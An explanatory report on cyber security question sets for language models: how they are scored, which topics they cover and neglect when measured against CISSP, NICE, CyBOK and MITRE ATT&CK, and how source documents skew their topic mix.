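# Which security topics language model cyber question sets cover, and which they neglect

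## What a cyber security question set measures

A cyber security question set, often called a benchmark, is a fixed collection of questions with an answer key. Researchers use it to measure what a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, knows about attacking and defending computers. Most of the questions are multiple choice, because a program can mark thousands of those without a human. The result is usually a single percentage, which depends both on how good the model is and on which topics the questions cover.

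Two sample questions show how far apart those topics can be, since a person could easily know the answer to one and not the other. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which presents a general test of 57 subjects known as MMLU, includes a question about Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software. The model has to pick the reason why anti-virus scanners would have missed an attack using the flaw. Scanners look for malicious code, and a Heartbleed attack steals secrets without injecting any. *SecBench* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about an organization that learns its file-transfer service has serious weaknesses and shuts the service down. The model must choose whether this is risk reduction, avoidance, transfer or acceptance, and the keyed answer is avoidance.

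### The main sets

MMLU Computer Security is the oldest of the common sets. It is the security part of Hendrycks and colleagues' MMLU test and has 100 test questions on subjects such as cryptography and malware. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which describes a security model from Cisco, gives the number as 116, probably because it includes the questions set aside for writing prompts and tuning.

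For *SecEval*, a project of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, Guancheng Li, Yifeng Li and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write 2,126 questions from textbooks, official documentation and industry standards. For *CyberMetric*, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024), working mainly at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, used the older GPT-3.5 to write 10,000 questions from more than 100,000 pages. CyberMetric also comes in smaller versions of 80, 500 and 2,000 questions.

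SecBench, which Tencent and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University built in 2024, is larger still, with 44,823 multiple-choice and 3,087 short-answer questions. Most are in Chinese, and most came from a public question-writing contest. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found only 3,000 questions in the public release, 661 of them multiple choice in English. *CS-Eval* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) has 4,369 questions in Chinese and English, sorted into 42 subcategories. Some of the questions are true/false or open-ended.

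Two other sets from 2024 are deliberately narrower. CTIBench-MCQ, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, has 2,500 questions on threat intelligence, the work of collecting and interpreting information about attackers. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) introduces it as part of a larger group of tests. WMDP-Cyber has 1,987 questions about knowledge that could help someone carry out an attack. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and other institutions, describes the full set of 3,668 questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

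CSEBenchmark, the newest of the eight, comes from *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025), by Wang, Zhou and colleagues at Zhongguancun Laboratory and Tsinghua University. Its 11,050 questions are based on a list of 345 things a security expert should know.

Seven of the eight sets predate 2025, and their makers tested them on models that newer ones have long since overtaken, but researchers still report scores on them. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) gives scores on CTIBench-MCQ, SecEval and the 2,000-question CyberMetric, while the Cisco report uses CTIBench-MCQ, MMLU Computer Security and 595 English questions from SecBench. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) tested their own security model on CyberMetric and CTIBench, among others. New versions do not seem to replace the old sets. In *AthenaBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) extended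 CTIBench with updated data and harder tasks, but *MiST* (2026), a paper on training models further for security, reports scores on AthenaBench alongside CTIBench-MCQ, SecEval and MMLU Computer Security.

### How an answer becomes a score

The model receives a question, its lettered options and usually an instruction to reply with a letter. There are then two ways to find out what it chose. Hendrycks and colleagues looked at the probability that the model gave to each of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next piece of text, and took the highest. The alternative is to let the model write a reply and have a program pull the letter out. In the simplest scheme each match with the key earns one point, and

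accuracy = questions answered correctly ÷ questions asked.

With four options and one right answer, blind guessing gives 25%, so a score of 30% is close to knowing nothing.

A model's score can change greatly depending on whether its answers are read from its probabilities or its written replies. Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on eight security benchmarks and varied the marking. On a 30,000-question set that Suryanto and colleagues had published with their model, Google's Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by written replies, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 rose from 59.2% to 85.9%. A simple technical fault can distort scores even more. SecEval's test script limits replies to five tokens (word fragments), but the service through which Berriche and colleagues reached OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% because stray letters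 in the error messages were marked as correct answers. With the limit at 16, it scored 81.4%.

Some questions have more than one right option. Jing and colleagues give a point for these only if the model picks exactly the right combination, and SecEval scores them the same way. Four options allow 15 combinations, so a random guess among them succeeds about one time in 15, compared with 25% of the time when only one option is right.

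Wang and colleagues are stricter still. They move the right answer through all four positions, ask the question five times in each, and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. A model that always answers "A" would get about a quarter of an ordinary four-option set right but none of this one. The researchers are lenient in one respect, because they try up to three styles of prompt and keep the best result. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85.42% under these rules and a similar 88.89% on the full CyberMetric, which uses a quite different procedure.

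Faulty questions can make 100% an unreasonable ceiling for a score. Experts spent more than 200 hours checking CyberMetric, but Tihanyi and colleagues still estimate that 2–3% of its 10,000 questions are faulty, for instance because two options are right or the answer is out of date. A gap between two published scores may therefore come from the marking or the answer key, and both have to be kept fixed to measure how the choice of topics affects a score.

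### A sample from a larger field

A question set can only sample the field of security, which runs from the mathematics of ciphers, through taking apart compiled programs to see how they work, to writing a company's risk policy. Few people know all of it. Tihanyi and colleagues gave an 80-question subset of their set to 30 volunteers, who worked without books or the internet. The best of them, who held a doctorate and three professional certificates, got 71 right. Experienced participants averaged about 72%, after the researchers excluded two beginners found to have used GPT-3.5.

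The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable, had more than 900 categories by May 2024, according to Alam and colleagues. A set with one question on each category would be nine times as long as MMLU Computer Security and would still cover only software flaws.

Adding more questions chosen in the same way makes a score more precise but doesn't fix gaps in what the set covers. A model that gets 80% right on 100 questions has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way (at the usual 95% level), and on 10,000 questions the margin falls below 1 point. That calculation assumes the questions are drawn at random from the whole field, as a pollster can draw names from a register of voters. There is no such register of security knowledge, so the makers of a set work from the documents, exams and contributors they can get. If they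 hardly touched cloud security, the score from a set 100 times larger, with questions chosen in the same way, would still hardly reflect what a model knows about it.

*SecEval* lists an uneven spread of questions among its limitations. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier sets for overemphasizing some areas and arbitrarily neglecting others, but acknowledge that their own set is also skewed.

### Coverage, domain share, target mix and imbalance

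Suppose a set of 100 questions has 40 on governance (security policy, risk management, law, standards and audit), 2 on cloud security and 58 on other topics. Governance and cloud security are *domains*, or named topic areas.

The *domain share* is the fraction of the set that falls in a domain, here 40% for governance and 2% for cloud security. If questions may carry several labels, a domain's share of the questions can differ from its share of the labels. For example, if five of the governance questions also concerned the cloud, cloud security would have 7% of the questions but 7 of the 105 labels, or 6.7%.

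*Coverage* is whether a domain has any questions, and how many of its subtopics they reach. Cloud security has two questions in this set, but they cover few of its subtopics. If each question deals with one subtopic, the two might reach storage permissions and encryption keys and miss everything else about the cloud. Two questions are also too few to measure a model's knowledge of cloud security well, since its accuracy on them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that knew nothing about the cloud could still score 98% overall.

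Whether 2% is too little depends on what the set is for. A *target mix* is a stated list of the shares that somebody wants, and *imbalance* is the difference between the actual shares and that target. Here are the same 100 questions against the wishes of two imaginary buyers:

| Domain | Share of questions | Cloud team's target | Imbalance (points) | Audit team's target | Imbalance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
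| Governance | 40% | 10% | +30 | 45% | −5 |
| Cloud security | 2% | 30% | −28 | 5% | −3 |
| Everything else | 58% | 60% | −2 | 50% | +8 |

The set is nearly right for the auditors but almost useless to the cloud team, so calling a set imbalanced is meaningful only relative to a named target. Instead of inventing a target, one can use a *reference taxonomy*, an established list of security topics drawn up for another purpose. Three well-known ones are the domains of the CISSP (a professional exam), the NICE framework (a US government list of security work and skills) and CyBOK (an academic map of the field).

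### Why the mix matters to the people who use the scores

Some buyers use the scores to choose a model for security work. Yu and colleagues offer CS-Eval partly to help with that choice, and Berriche and colleagues observe that buyers often pick specialized security models by their leaderboard rank. This works only if the questions resemble the job. Wang and colleagues tried to match models to jobs by scoring each model on the knowledge that six real positions require. GPT-4o was the best fit for a senior intelligence analyst at Google, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was the best fit for a privacy engineer at Amazon, though the two were only half a point apart on the whole set. Newer models have replaced both, but a small lead in overall score can still disappear when the topics are weighted to match the job.

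The other use is to judge whether a model knows things that would help an attacker. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows.

A low score is reassuring only if the question set covers what attackers need to know. Li and colleagues therefore planned WMDP-Cyber around the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to what an intruder does once inside. They also removed sensitive material before publishing, so the set deliberately leaves out the most dangerous knowledge and tests knowledge close to it.

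Developers also use more general sets for this purpose. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) uses CyberMetric, CTIBench and a set of questions on software weaknesses as part of a baseline for offensive skill, alongside practical challenges and attacks by human experts. The model scored above 85% on CyberMetric, but that overall score includes questions on compliance and disaster recovery, which are of little use to an intruder.

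At least one developer no longer relies on multiple choice to test cyber skills. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists WMDP questions under biology and chemistry, but its cyber section has HackerBench and CyberGym, in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software. WMDP's cyber questions are still easy to run, because Inspect Evals' *WMDP* offers them as a separate test within the UK government's open collection of model tests.

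In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), an earlier Amazon evaluation, the new model did clearly better than its predecessor on a pool of public security questions, but the improvement did not carry over to hands-on hacking puzzles. Amazon interprets this to mean that more factual knowledge had not made the model better at attacking. That may well be right, but the result would look the same if the model had mostly improved on topics the puzzles don't cover. Readers cannot tell which explanation is correct from a single pooled score when the mix of topics is not reported.

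## What the CISSP domains, the NICE framework and CyBOK each cover

The CISSP domains are meant for examining professionals, the NICE framework for describing jobs, and CyBOK for planning courses, so the three divide security into topics differently and give different amounts of space to attacks.

### CISSP: what an experienced generalist should know

CISSP stands for Certified Information Systems Security Professional, a certificate from the membership organization ISC2 that covers both technical and managerial knowledge. According to ISC2's *CISSP Certification Exam Outline Summary*, candidates need five years of full-time experience in at least two of the exam's eight domains, although a relevant degree can replace one of those years. The exam has 100 to 150 questions, which ISC2 divides among the domains by fixed average weights:

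| Domain | Weight | Numbered objectives | Examples of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and Risk Management | 16% | 12 | Ethics, law, policy, risk analysis, staff vetting |
| Asset Security | 10% | 6 | Classifying, keeping and destroying data |
| Security Architecture and Engineering | 13% | 10 | Secure design, cryptography, protecting buildings |
| Communication and Network Security | 13% | 3 | Network protocols, segmentation, remote access |
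| Identity and Access Management | 13% | 6 | Logins, permissions, user accounts |
| Security Assessment and Testing | 12% | 5 | Audits, vulnerability assessments, penetration tests |
| Security Operations | 13% | 15 | Monitoring, investigations, incidents, disaster recovery |
| Software Development Security | 10% | 5 | Secure coding, development methods, bought-in software |

The weights come from a job task analysis, a study of what people in a profession do at work, which ISC2 runs every three years. ISC2 identifies the tasks security professionals perform, has its members check the exam's content against them, and adjusts the exam where the two differ. According to ISC2's *Changes to CISSP Exam Weighting* (2023), after the latest analysis ISC2 moved one percentage point, equal to one question in a 100-question exam, from software development to risk management, starting on April 15, 2024.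 The other six weights stayed the same.

The weights therefore depend on the judgment of ISC2's members, many of whom passed an earlier version of the same exam. This is a sensible way to keep the certificate relevant to its holders' jobs, but it does not measure how much there is to know in each domain. The number of objectives in a domain does not predict its weight either. Communication and Network Security has 3 of the outline's 62 objectives and Security Operations has 15, yet each gets 13% of the exam. A target mix based on objective counts would give them 5% and 24%.

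Governance makes up more than 16% of the exam, because other domains also cover parts of it. Asset Security includes compliance requirements for data, Security Assessment and Testing includes audits, and Security Operations includes some business continuity planning.

### NICE: what people in security jobs do

The NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity is meant to give governments, companies and universities a shared vocabulary for describing security work. NICE stands for the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education, which the US standards institute NIST leads. NIST's *Change Logs* dates the first official edition to 2017, after about a decade of development.

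The NICE framework consists of more than 2,000 short statements, each describing a task, a piece of knowledge or a skill. NIST (2025) defines tasks as work to be done, and knowledge and skills as what someone must know or be able to do to complete it. For example, one task is to develop a policy on supply chain risk, one knowledge statement covers tools for managing system configuration, and one skill is writing policies that reflect legal and organizational requirements.

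NIST combines these statements into work roles, such as Digital Evidence Analysis or Insider Threat Analysis. A role is a group of tasks that someone is responsible for, and CISA, the US cyber security agency, warns that it is not the same as a job title. NIST also groups knowledge and skills by subject, such as cryptography, into 11 competency areas.

Version 2.2.0, from April 28, 2026, is the current one. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) counts 962 tasks, 693 knowledge statements and 556 skills. The 42 work roles fall into five categories:

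- Oversight and Governance
- Design and Development
- Implementation and Operation
- Protection and Defense
- Investigation

The only new role in that version is for managing security risks in supply chains. It brings Oversight and Governance to 17 roles, about 40% of the total, although the number of roles does not measure how many people do the work or how much they need to know.

NIST drafts changes to the NICE framework with specialists and publishes them for comment before adopting them. In a comment round that closed in February 2026, it proposed two more roles in Oversight and Governance, one for risk management and one for managing learning programs. If NIST adopts both and changes nothing else, that category will have 19 of the framework's 44 roles.

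The NICE framework no longer includes roles for offensive operations. In March 2025, NIST removed two categories, Cyberspace Effects and Cyberspace Intelligence, which together contained 12 roles (*NICE Framework Components v2.0.0*, 2025). One was Exploitation Analysis, which involved finding ways to penetrate a target's network. Another was Target Network Analysis, which involved working out how targets communicate and operate. These roles now appear only in the Defense Department's Cyber Workforce Framework.

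NIST removed the roles because they come under the parts of US law that govern military and intelligence operations, whereas NICE is for general use. Their absence is therefore not a measure of how important it is to understand attacks, and a civilian role called Vulnerability Analysis still covers testing an organization's own systems for weaknesses. Some of the offensive content also remains. NIST withdrew 275 of the 789 statements attached to the 12 roles and kept the rest because another role or competency area uses them or because they might be useful later, so some now belong to no role.

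Researchers who use NICE as a yardstick have to say which version they mean. *Bridging Cybersecurity Practice and Law* (McGuan, Raghavan and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2017 edition, with its 1,006 tasks and 634 knowledge statements, because the project began before the revision. NIST allows continued use of old versions, but a question about breaking into a foreign network would match a work role in the 2017 edition and might match none in the current one.

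### CyBOK: what the field has established

The Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK) is a guide, more than 1,000 pages long, to what specialists broadly accept as the foundations of the subject. The British government has funded it since 2017, and the University of Bristol has led the work. According to *Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the guide is meant to support education and professional training. The NCSC uses it to describe the content of the university degrees it certifies.

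To decide what belonged in it, the team consulted specialists and analyzed textbooks, calls for conference papers, standards and existing certificates, as CyBOK's scoping document describes. Version 1.0 appeared in October 2019 with 19 knowledge areas. Version 1.1 followed in July 2021 and added two more, Formal Methods for Security and Applied Cryptography. CyBOK (2021) arranges the 21 areas in five broad categories:

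| Category | Knowledge areas |
|---|---|
| Human, Organisational and Regulatory Aspects | Risk Management & Governance; Law & Regulation; Human Factors; Privacy & Online Rights |
| Attacks and Defences | Malware & Attack Technologies; Adversarial Behaviours; Security Operations & Incident Management; Forensics |
| Systems Security | Authentication, Authorisation & Accountability; Cryptography; Distributed Systems Security; Formal Methods for Security; Operating Systems & Virtualisation Security |
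| Software and Platform Security | Software Security; Web & Mobile Security; Secure Software Lifecycle |
| Infrastructure Security | Applied Cryptography; Network Security; Hardware Security; Cyber-Physical Systems Security; Physical Layer & Telecommunications Security |

An introductory chapter explains basic definitions and principles but does not count as an area.

Version 1.1 of CyBOK still appears to be the latest. Rashid's *CyBOK Updates and Future Plans* presents it as the current text, along with an index that matches more than 13,000 terms to the areas they belong to. Anyone may propose a change, and the team publishes separate guides on narrower topics. The NCSC expected a community interest company, a British form of social enterprise, to take over CyBOK fully in summer 2026.

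CyBOK is deliberately slow to change. Rashid (2024), in *Foundations and Resources for the Community*, says it focuses on the established foundation of the subject and leaves out topics that are still emerging. A recent attack method may therefore be missing because specialists have not yet agreed on what is known about it. CyBOK also doesn't weight its areas, so a researcher who wants to derive a target mix of questions from it has to choose the weights. Weighting all 21 areas equally would give the human, organizational and regulatory category 4/21, or 19%.

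### The yardsticks tilt too

Because CyBOK aims to span the whole subject, its makers have used it to measure other lists. *A Framework for Mapping Organisational Workforce Knowledge Profile in Cyber Security* (Nautiyal and Rashid, 2024) uses it to compare two certificates. The paper puts 33% of CISSP in the human, organizational and regulatory category, compared with 75% of CISM, the Certified Information Security Manager certificate from the professional association ISACA.

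Rashid, Nautiyal and colleagues, in *CyBOK Mapping Framework*, explain how they arrived at the figure for CISSP:

1. They listed the headings and subheadings in ISC2's official reference book for the exam.
2. Two researchers together assigned ten headings from each of the eight domains to CyBOK areas, so as to agree on how to read them.
3. The same two assigned the remaining headings separately and then discussed their differences.
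4. A senior researcher reviewed the results and corrected mistakes.

The 33% is a share of headings in a book, not of exam questions, which partly explains why it is about twice the 16% weight of CISSP's first domain. The other reason is that CyBOK's category is broader, since it includes privacy and human behavior and covers related headings from all eight domains. However, the researchers set aside headings outside CyBOK's scope, such as screening job candidates and the physical security of buildings. Both are in the CISSP outline, and many people would classify candidate screening as governance.

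CyBOK (2024), a booklet of such mappings, shows that some professional certificates give more weight to the human, organizational and regulatory category than CISSP does. ISACA's certificate in risk and information systems control has 61% in that category, and a certificate in information risk management from BCS, the British computing society, has 87%. Risk management and governance alone accounts for 69% of CISM. This emphasis is expected in certificates for managers and risk specialists, but it matters if someone uses the study guides to write questions for a language model.

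University and professional curricula lean the same way, though less steeply. In 2018 Hallett, Larson and Rashid, in *Mirror, Mirror, On the Wall*, compared four curricular frameworks with the original 19 CyBOK areas:

- the knowledge framework of the Institute of Information Security Professionals (IISP), a British professional body
- a university curriculum from a joint task force of computing societies (JTF)
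- the 2017 edition of NICE
- the NCSC's requirements for certified master's degrees

The researchers broke each framework into its smallest topics and assigned each topic to a single area where one fitted. For example, they put a requirement to list the laws that affect an organization under Law & Regulation. The human, organizational and regulatory category received more than an equal share of the assigned topics in all four frameworks. By their counts, it received about a third in the IISP, JTF and NICE frameworks and just over a quarter in the NCSC's.

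A second researcher repeated the work on a tenth of the topics, and agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The larger problem was that only 206 of the 630 NICE knowledge statements fitted anywhere in CyBOK, while nearly all the topics in the JTF and NCSC frameworks did. The NICE statements that didn't fit included general computing topics, such as algorithms and databases, as well as locking cabinets and gathering intelligence unrelated to computers. The comparison therefore covers only about a third of NICE's knowledge statements, and it uses an edition that still had the offensive roles.

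Together with these results, CISSP's 33% suggests that about a third is fairly normal for a broad security syllabus. But a question set with 40% of its questions in CyBOK's human, organizational and regulatory category would be 7 points above the CISSP mapping, 35 points below the CISM mapping and 21 points above an equal split of CyBOK's areas. Someone defending or attacking the set could choose the comparison that best supported their case.

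Agreement between syllabuses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some draw on others. The JTF curriculum is partly based on NICE, and CyBOK's team studied existing certificates when choosing its areas. *Bridging the Cyber Security Skills Gap*, which compares CyBOK, NICE and two other frameworks, notes that the makers also have their own priorities.

Hallett and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the common mix of topics is the right one. Experts in an earlier study ranked secure programming, operating system security and trustworthy hardware among the most important concepts in security, and legal and operational matters lower. The four curricula had relatively few topics in the CyBOK areas that contain the higher-ranked concepts. Counting topics doesn't measure how much depth or time a course gives each one, so the mismatch may be smaller in the classroom.

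### Where the attack topics sit

CISSP has no domain for attacking systems. Penetration testing, in which testers try to break in with the owner's permission, is one of ten items under a single objective in Security Assessment and Testing. If ISC2 split that domain's 12% of the exam evenly among its objectives, and then among their items, penetration testing would get about a quarter of 1%, or less than one question. ISC2 sets no weights below the domain level, but the real share would be small even if it were several times higher. Some attacks appear under other objectives. One lists ways to break cryptography, such as side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces like timing, and another covers weaknesses in source code.

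The CISSP outline does not mention reverse engineering, which means taking apart a finished program to see how it works. Cloud computing appears in several domains, but mostly from the system owner's point of view. Candidates must know how to assess cloud-based systems, connect logins to a cloud service and judge the risks of cloud software they buy. The exam could include a question on how an intruder would exploit a badly configured cloud account, but the outline doesn't require one.

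NICE lost its most clearly offensive roles in 2025. The 2017 edition had at least a knowledge statement on tools for analyzing malicious software, which McGuan and colleagues quote as listing IDA Pro, a standard reverse-engineering program, among its examples. No current role or competency area is devoted to reverse engineering. Cloud Security is one of the 11 competency areas, but NIST has been adding knowledge and skill statements to these areas gradually since 2024. By April 2026 it had published them for four areas: cyber resiliency, AI security, cryptography, and DevSecOps (building security into software development). The cloud area still had only a title and a description.

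CyBOK devotes more space to attacks than the other two do. Malware & Attack Technologies covers the technical details of exploits, which are methods or programs that take advantage of a weakness, and Adversarial Behaviours covers attackers' motives and methods. If all 21 areas had equal weight, these two would make up about 10% of CyBOK. Software Security also covers the programming errors that make exploits possible, though it emphasizes avoiding and detecting them. None of the 21 one-line descriptions mentions reverse engineering, which fits best under Malware & Attack Technologies because that area includes ways of analyzing malicious software.

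CyBOK's description of Distributed Systems Security lists clouds alongside peer-to-peer networks, shared data centers and distributed ledgers. Course designers tend to neglect this area, which received 2% or less of the assigned topics in each of the four frameworks that Hallett and colleagues compared. According to CyBOK (2025), a guide to cloud security was in preparation in November 2025. Its planned themes, such as best practice and the risks of poor design, are again mainly defenders' concerns.

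A researcher who sorted questions by these three lists could therefore miss a serious gap. A question set might have many questions on cloud security and malware but none on how intruders use a stolen cloud account.

### ATT&CK: what attackers have been seen to do

MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains a catalogue called ATT&CK that fills much of this gap. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' methods, based on real-world observations. The catalogue has three levels. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as obtaining login details. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as guessing passwords. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique, such as trying one common password on many accounts.

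The current version of MITRE ATT&CK, version 20, dates from October 13, 2026. Its main part covers attacks on organizations' computer systems and has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Separate parts cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. Sorting a question set by the two CISSP objectives and two CyBOK areas on attacks may be enough to show that it has some questions about attacks. Sorting it by the 227 techniques can also show which attacks the questions cover, and whether 50 questions cover 50 techniques or are all about phishing.

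ATT&CK also treats cloud services as separate targets. According to *Archived Projects*, MITRE expanded this material because defenders could not see well enough what attackers were doing in the cloud. ATT&CK now has separate tables for rented infrastructure, such as virtual machines and storage, for cloud-hosted applications, and for office suites such as Microsoft 365. The table for cloud-hosted applications lists seven techniques for obtaining credentials and four for moving from one system to another, so it is easy to check whether a question set has any questions on either.

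MITRE revises its ATT&CK catalogue much more often than CISSP or CyBOK is revised. In April 2026 it split the long-standing Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Version 20, released in October, added techniques involving AI and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Frequent revision keeps the catalogue current, but two measurements of the same question set can differ because the catalogue has changed. As with NICE, researchers should state which version they used.

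ATT&CK has limits even for offensive topics. It records only what somebody has noticed and reported, so it misses successful attacks that nobody detected. It has no weights, so a technique that intruders use every day counts the same as a rare one. Most importantly, it describes what attackers do with an exploit more fully than how they find the weakness and write the exploit. A question about exploiting a public web server fits easily, but a question about what a given fragment of compiled code does may fit nowhere, even though people need to read compiled code both to develop exploits and to analyze malware.

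### Choosing a yardstick for a question

The choice of framework depends on what a researcher wants to know about the question set. CISSP suits a researcher checking whether the set resembles an exam for experienced security generalists. It is the only one of the four with published percentages, so it gives a target mix without further assumptions. However, a set could match that mix exactly and still have almost nothing on exploitation.

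NICE suits an employer who wants to know whether a question set covers a particular job. The employer can list the knowledge statements for that work role and count how many have questions. Skill statements are harder to check this way, because a multiple-choice question can test knowledge of how to do a task but not the ability to do it. The Defense Department's framework is the right reference for offensive military or intelligence jobs.

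CyBOK can show which parts of established security knowledge a question set barely covers. It works less well for questions about using particular tools. For example, Rashid and colleagues regard writing rules for Snort, a program that watches networks for intrusions, as a skill and match it only to the underlying idea of detecting misuse. Two sets could therefore cover the same CyBOK areas even if one tests principles and the other tests working commands.

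Researchers can use ATT&CK to check which known attack techniques a question set covers, including those against cloud services, but not to decide how large the offensive share of a general set should be. None of the four has a separate domain for reverse engineering. A researcher interested in it has to add a category, or questions on the subject will be counted under malware, software security or "other".

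## How source material decides which topics get questions

Makers of question sets usually choose a list of topics, collect documents, turn the documents into questions and remove the faulty ones. A topic can gain or lose questions at each step. Few makers report how much each step changed the mix of topics, so readers often have to infer from the method why a topic has many questions or few.

### Choosing the topics

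Wang and colleagues took CSEBenchmark's topics from three career roadmaps, which are study guides listing what someone should learn for a job. Two come from roadmap.sh, a popular community website, one for security experts and the other for ethical hackers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. The third, *From Power Button to PWN*, comes from an online hacking and programming community. Merging the three gave 345 knowledge points in seven subdomains.

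These points differ greatly in scope. One covers all of Python, while another covers only the difference between two ways of guessing passwords. A subject that the roadmaps barely mention gets few or no questions, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that hardware security may be underrepresented.

To choose topics for CS-Eval, Yu and colleagues started with three years of session and paper titles from four leading academic security conferences. They also studied other benchmarks and asked engineers who use language models in security what they needed to test. The project's repository, CS-Eval (2024), lists the 11 resulting main categories. AI security and supply chain security each have one, but no category is named for governance or compliance. A likely reason is that the conferences are mainly technical, but Yu and colleagues do not explain the choice.

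Jing and colleagues chose SecBench's nine domains in several rounds of brainstorming, and two of the nine are "security management" and "security standards and regulations". However, they used the list mainly to label questions they had already collected. Labeling at that stage can reveal a shortage of cloud questions but doesn't prevent it.

### How CSEBenchmark's 345 points became 11,050 questions

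Wang and colleagues turned their list into questions as follows:

1. Two security practitioners labeled each point as factual (to be memorized), conceptual (to be understood) or procedural (to be practiced). A more experienced expert settled disagreements.
2. The researchers collected one English source for each point. They used short roadmap or wiki entries for factual points, textbooks or reputable websites for conceptual ones, and official documentation or tutorials for procedural ones.
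3. They split long sources by chapter, so that each piece would make sense by itself.
4. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo listed the topics in each piece and wrote five questions on each topic.

The number of questions on a knowledge point therefore depended on how many topics the model found in its source, and longer sources contain more topics. These are the totals by subdomain, after the researchers removed duplicates and faulty questions:

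| Subdomain | Knowledge points | Share of points | Source text (thousand tokens) | Questions | Share of questions | Questions per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security skills and knowledge | 175 | 50.7% | about 2,900 | 3,759 | 34.0% | 21 |
| Programming | 6 | 1.7% | 2,000 | 2,536 | 23.0% | 423 |
| Web | 6 | 1.7% | 1,800 | 2,202 | 19.9% | 367 |
| Operating systems | 39 | 11.3% | about 700 | 1,108 | 10.0% | 28 |
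| Networking | 73 | 21.2% | about 700 | 1,065 | 9.6% | 15 |
| Cloud | 21 | 6.1% | 107 | 219 | 2.0% | 10 |
| Fundamental IT skills | 25 | 7.2% | 42 | 161 | 1.5% | 6 |

Web and programming together have 12 of the 345 points but 43% of the questions. Cloud has more points than the two combined but only 2% of the questions. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute this skew to the design of the roadmaps and the length of the source texts.

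Based on the table, cloud would have about 673 questions and web about 192 if every knowledge point had received the same number. The roadmaps alone would have given cloud three and a half times as many questions as web. The sources reversed that, and web ended up with ten times as many as cloud.

The researchers meant the topic count to reflect how much information a text contained, so that a dense page would yield more questions than a wordy one. For long sources, density made little difference. Web and programming both have about one question per 800 tokens, as do the procedural points in the security subdomain. The model apparently found topics at a fairly steady rate, so longer sources produced more questions.

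Even a very short source contains at least one topic, so it gets about five questions. The 121 factual points average 5.5 questions each, and the 88 procedural points average 91. This difference explains much of cloud's small total. The practitioners labeled 15 cloud points factual and 6 conceptual, so the researchers had no reason to collect a long cloud manual. Judging by the procedure, cloud would probably have gained hundreds of questions if the practitioners had labeled a few points procedural, such as setting storage permissions from the command line.

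GPT-4-Turbo's biases seem to have mattered less. Wang and colleagues used four models to extract topics from the sources, and each model's topics had a similar spread of meanings, though the test covered only three of the 345 knowledge points. They also checked 500 randomly chosen questions by hand and found a matching passage in the source material for every one. A subject missing from the sources was therefore unlikely to get any questions, even if GPT-4-Turbo could have written some about it.

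### What the other sets took from documents

Tihanyi and colleagues built CyberMetric from standards, books, research papers and RFCs, which define internet protocols. They split the text into 8,000-token pieces and had GPT-3.5 write ten questions on each, or one per 800 tokens. CSEBenchmark arrived at almost exactly the same rate by counting topics. Tihanyi and colleagues wanted to represent each publication fairly and avoid generating 1,000 repetitive questions from a ten-page document. But at a fixed rate, a 400-page standard gets 40 times as many questions as a ten-page paper on a new attack.

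Length can't fully explain CyberMetric's mix, though. The model generated 11,000 questions, which would require 8.8 million tokens of text at the stated rate. The researchers say they collected 100,000 pages, so that would be at most 88 tokens a page, while a normal page has several hundred. Either they used only part of the material or the rate was lower than stated.

Each of the seven groups in CyberMetric has exactly 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 questions. These round numbers suggest that somebody fixed the size of each group, although Tihanyi and colleagues do not describe any quotas. The largest group, with 2,000 questions, covers NIST guidelines and RFCs, so it is defined by the source of its questions rather than their subject.

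The link between sources and topics is clearer in SecEval, whose makers say which documents they chose for which subjects:

| Source | Subjects it was meant to supply |
|---|---|
| Textbooks from courses at Berkeley and MIT | Network security, memory safety, web security, cryptography |
| Apple, Android and Windows documentation | System and application security |
| Guides from Mozilla and OWASP, a nonprofit for software security | Web and application security |
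| Common Weakness Enumeration | Vulnerabilities |
| MITRE's ATT&CK and D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defenses | Penetration testing |

The three smallest of SecEval's nine topics are the only ones that relied on the textbooks alone. Cryptography has 14 questions, memory safety (errors in how programs use memory) has 48 and network security has 230. Web security, which drew on the Mozilla and OWASP guides as well as the textbooks, has 773. System security, which drew on the manuals of three large companies, has 1,065. Some questions count toward more than one topic. SecEval acknowledges the imbalance without explaining it, but the choice of sources fits the pattern well.

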